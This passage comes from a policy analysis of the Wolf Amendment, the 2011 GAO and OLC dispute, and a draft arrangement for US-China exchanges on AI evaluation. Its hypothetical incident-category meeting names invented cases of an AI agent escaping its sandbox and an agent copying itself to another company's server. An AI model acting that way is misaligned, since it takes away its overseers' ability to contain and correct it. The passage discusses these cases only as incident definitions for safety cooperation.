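On the third step, OLC cited Justice Byron White, who had rejected the idea that Congress could weaken the president's pardon power by refusing him money for pen and paper. OLC applied the fourth step broadly, to include staff preparation, travel, translation, meals and small gifts. It also included support for a working group of business and university experts, as long as the group's advice helped officials negotiate.

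OLC considered part of the ban valid. It accepted that Congress could forbid OSTP from doing non-diplomatic work to carry out an agreement. For example, if OSTP and China agreed on energy efficiency targets, Congress could refuse to fund OSTP meetings with American companies about how to reach those targets. But Congress couldn't stop OSTP from studying how well an agreement had worked in order to prepare for the next negotiation.

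OLC also found that the ban covered only dealings that were both bilateral and in some sense cooperative. OSTP could therefore keep its seat on the committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks, even when the committee negotiated conditions with a Chinese buyer.

### Which argument is better

GAO and OLC could both have been right, because GAO decided that OSTP had broken the law as written, and OLC decided that part of the law was invalid. An official at OSTP still had to choose which to follow. Knowing violations of the Antideficiency Act can be crimes, but the Justice Department, which would have to prosecute them, had told OSTP that it could go ahead. Wolf nevertheless asked the department to hold Holdren "to full account", according to SpaceNews.

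OLC's claim that the president must be free to communicate with foreign governments is well established. Its claim that Congress may not restrict which officials he uses is weaker, because OLC relied heavily on its own earlier opinions and on statements by presidents, who have an interest in the answer. In *Zivotofsky v. Kerry*, a 2015 case about passports, the Supreme Court held that only the president can recognize foreign governments, but it declined to endorse the broader claim that he has exclusive authority over diplomatic relations. The case didn't concern spending conditions, so it doesn't settle the question, but it gives Congress a better argument than it had in 2011.

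Under OLC's reasoning, the ban would also barely restrict OSTP, because most of OSTP's work with China consists of meetings and preparation for them, and OLC counted nearly all of this as diplomacy. The ban restricts NASA much more, because building an instrument or analysing lunar soil with a Chinese institute is hard to describe as diplomacy.

SpaceNews reported that at a hearing on 2 November 2011, Holdren relied on OLC's opinion and Wolf replied that following the law "is not voluntary". Sixteen days later, Congress enacted the version of the ban that allows certified activities. This gave OSTP a way to meet Chinese officials lawfully without either side conceding the constitutional point.

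### Applying the dispute to AI talks

The table applies both offices' reasoning to four things CAISI might want to do, assuming Congress had added it to section 526. Neither office has ruled on any of them.

| Activity | GAO's approach | OLC's approach |
|---|---|---|
| **A CAISI expert joins Bessent's talks with China** | CAISI needs a certification | Diplomacy, so Congress can't forbid it |
| **CAISI staff write a briefing for those talks** | CAISI needs a certification | Allowed if the talks require it |
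| **CAISI and a Shanghai laboratory run the same benchmark and compare results** | CAISI needs a certification | Congress could probably forbid it |
| **CAISI downloads and tests a Chinese model on its own** | Outside the ban, because it isn't bilateral | Outside the ban, for the same reason |

If the executive branch followed OLC, a ban would restrict engineers much more than political officials. Bessent could still discuss testing with Vice-Premier He Lifeng, but CAISI might not be able to compare benchmark scores with Shanghai. A ban could therefore stop routine technical exchanges while still allowing talks between the officials who have the most reason to add other issues to the agenda.

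Congress would have a stronger legal position if it refused to fund CAISI's international work at all. OLC limited its conclusion to cases in which Congress had otherwise provided the money. But refusing funds would end CAISI's work with allies unless Congress funded that work separately.

### How long each arrangement lasts

The Wolf Amendment formally has to be renewed far more often than the STA, yet it has been more durable.

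| | Wolf Amendment | STA |
|---|---|---|
| **Normal term** | One year | Five years |
| **Who renews it** | Congress and the president | The US and Chinese governments, without a Senate vote |
| **What happens if nobody acts** | It lapses, along with the agency's new money | It lapses |
| **Next deadline** | 11 December 2026, under a temporary spending law | August 2029 |

The temporary spending law dates from 2 September 2026, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Legislative Checklist 119th Congress* (2026). Such laws ordinarily keep the previous year's spending conditions, so the ban should still apply. By 30 November, Congress had enacted none of the 12 regular spending bills for the new fiscal year, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline With Iran War Funding Limits Still*.

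The law firm Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) reported in December that the White House budget office is preparing for another temporary funding law, which would last until 31 March. Democrats take control of Congress in January, and Akin expects that such a delay would let them reconsider policy riders. Repeal of the amendment still looks unlikely because it has had support from both parties. Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026) notes that the Senate's 60-vote threshold and a Republican president limit what Democrats can change, so they would also need Republican help.

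The Wolf Amendment's annual expiry does little to weaken the ban. If Congress misses the deadline, NASA loses the authority to spend new money on almost anything, including meetings with China. To end the ban while NASA is open, someone has to persuade Congress to drop the clause from a spending bill. The science and technology agreement (STA), by contrast, ends unless both governments agree to extend it. It lapsed in August 2024 when they ran out of time.

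Supporters of the ban still want to make it permanent. A House committee approved the NASA authorization bill containing the ban on 4 February 2026, but the full House had not voted on the bill by early September. If it doesn't become law before the new Congress begins in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Congress has much less control over the STA. The Congressional Research Service suggests Congress could require the State Department to hand over every agreement made under the STA and assess the research those agreements produce. Bills in the previous Congress would have required 30 days' notice before the department renewed the STA.

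The STA also depends on having people to run it. In December 2024, the department's Office of Science and Technology Cooperation was responsible for negotiating and overseeing such agreements. In April 2025, Mark Cohen cited press reports of a plan to close the office, but those reports do not establish that the department closed it. Closing it would not have ended the STA, because the agreement is between the two governments. But the department reviews proposed projects, so without experienced staff it would take longer to approve them or check them less carefully. An agreement on AI evaluation should therefore name the official responsible for it in each government, and a successor in case that official's office closes.

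### A draft arrangement

The table illustrates how a limited arrangement might work and is not a proposal from either government. The arrangement combines the Wolf Amendment's certification and notice to Congress with the STA's defined scope, reciprocity, protection for researchers and fixed term.

| Term | Draft rule | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| **Participants** | CAISI, Chinese institutions that Beijing lists by name, and experts whom either side names beforehand, including company staff | Wider than the 2024 STA |
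| **Scope** | Definitions and incident categories, reporting formats, test methods on an agreed list, public benchmarks on published models, and flaws in the other side's published models | STA |
| **Exclusions** | Private test questions, unpublished elicitation methods, access to unreleased models, and ways around the safeguards on one's own models | STA, but with a specific list |
| **Certification** | Once a year, the commerce secretary consults the FBI and certifies the kinds of contact planned | Wolf Amendment |
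| **Notice** | Congress receives the agenda and participants 30 days before a meeting. Urgent warnings go at once, and notice follows within three days | Wolf Amendment, with an exception |
| **Report afterwards** | Within 30 days, CAISI tells Congress what each side disclosed | New |
| **Reciprocity** | Each side brings the same kind of material to a meeting, and either can suspend meetings if the other doesn't | STA, but compulsory |
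| **Safety** | Neither government shall detain participants or stop them from leaving because of their work under the arrangement | STA, with "shall" and wider coverage |
| **End date** | Two years, unless both governments sign a renewal. Duties to protect confidential information continue | STA, with a shorter term |

The draft's most important change from the Wolf Amendment is dropping the "no risk" standard. Instead, the commerce secretary would certify that the agenda included nothing from the excluded list and that the expected safety benefit outweighed any help to Chinese developers. Officials would weigh benefits against risks only for subjects on the permitted list, so they could not use a large benefit to justify handing over private test questions.

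The secretary would certify the kinds of contact once a year, much as NASA did for the Chang'e-5 lunar samples. The FBI would have 21 days to reply, but it could not block a meeting by ignoring the request. If it missed the deadline, the secretary could proceed but would have to tell Congress that the FBI had not answered.

Certification and notice would be American rules, so China wouldn't need to sign them. The president could impose them on his own officials, which would avoid the constitutional dispute of 2011 because he would be limiting his own choices. A later president could drop them, though, unless Congress wrote them into law. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel might then object that they interfered with diplomacy. Its 2011 opinion dealt with a ban that had no certification procedure, so it doesn't settle that point.

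The term is two years because the list of safe methods would soon go out of date. A five-year agreement could easily outlast several generations of models.

### A meeting on incident categories

Suppose CAISI wants to hold a video meeting with Chinese testers on 1 March 2027 to agree which events count as AI incidents. The subject is on the permitted list, and the secretary has already certified such meetings for the year. CAISI sends Congress the agenda and participant list by 30 January.

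The agenda consists of ten short, invented cases. In one, an agent escapes from its sandbox but does no harm before engineers stop it. In another, an agent copies itself to another company's server. Each side marks beforehand which cases it would report to the other, and the meeting covers the ones they disagree on. The exchange is reciprocal because both sides contribute the same kind of material. Since the cases are invented, neither side has to disclose a real failure.

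A Chinese tester might then ask how an agent had escaped from an American laboratory the previous summer. The CAISI official leading the meeting could refer him to anything the laboratory had published, but could not say more because sandbox designs are not on the permitted list. Afterwards, CAISI would send Congress the ten cases, both sides' answers and a note of the question it had declined.

This meeting should go ahead. Even if it failed to produce a common definition, American officials would learn which events China did not intend to report.

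### A request for biological test questions

Suppose instead that a Shanghai laboratory is about to release a model and asks for the private questions CAISI uses to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The laboratory has a good reason to ask, because it wants to test its model before the public can download it.

CAISI would still have to refuse, without consulting the FBI or weighing the benefits, because the questions are on the excluded list. The questions could be used as training material, and they could also show which steps in making a weapon are hardest. CAISI could not check who saw them after they reached Shanghai.

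The exclusion would still apply if the laboratory offered its own private questions in return, because a reciprocal exchange would double the amount of dangerous material shared. The laboratory also couldn't get the questions by calling the request urgent. The exception for urgent warnings lets someone report a danger without waiting 30 days, but it adds nothing to the permitted list.

CAISI could instead offer to compare refusal rates, once the two sides agreed how many times to ask each question and how to report the results. The laboratory would write its own questions for its model, and CAISI could use its private questions on a published model.

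If CAISI refuses to share its questions, the laboratory's own questions might miss a danger that CAISI's would have revealed, and people in both countries would be at risk once the model was public. The draft still requires CAISI to refuse because it can't take the questions back after sharing them. If the two governments later came to trust a sealed testing environment, they could amend the rule to let CAISI run its questions without showing them to the laboratory.

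### What each side would object to

A supporter of exclusion would say that a written list can't control a conversation. After several friendly meetings, an American tester might answer a question she should have declined, and her report to Congress would omit it because she hadn't noticed the mistake. The draft could reduce this risk by requiring a security officer not involved in the testing to attend and keep a record. The officer would not catch every mistake, and someone who considers any leak unacceptable should reject the draft. But if the president followed OLC's advice, a ban on CAISI would not end official conversations about testing. Bessent or his successor could continue them, possibly without an engineer present who would recognize a dangerous question.

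A supporter of the STA would object that the draft imposes too much procedure on fairly harmless meetings. Most of the permitted material is close to public, yet CAISI would have to consult the FBI, notify Congress and report afterwards. Chinese participants would probably need their government's approval as well. The Secure World Foundation complains that the Wolf Amendment has given Chinese officials a pretext to deflect criticism of their lack of transparency. Those officials could use the draft's list of exclusions in the same way.

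Certification would be a burden, but certifying once a year would take much less work than certifying each meeting. The draft also permits private warnings about flaws in the other side's models, which are valuable and may include nonpublic information. Chinese officials would find it harder to blame American law for their silence, since the permitted list would be the same for both countries. If they still brought nothing to the meetings, CAISI could suspend the exchanges or let the arrangement expire after two years. If the exchanges went well, officials would have a record to show Congress when asking to add more test methods to the list.
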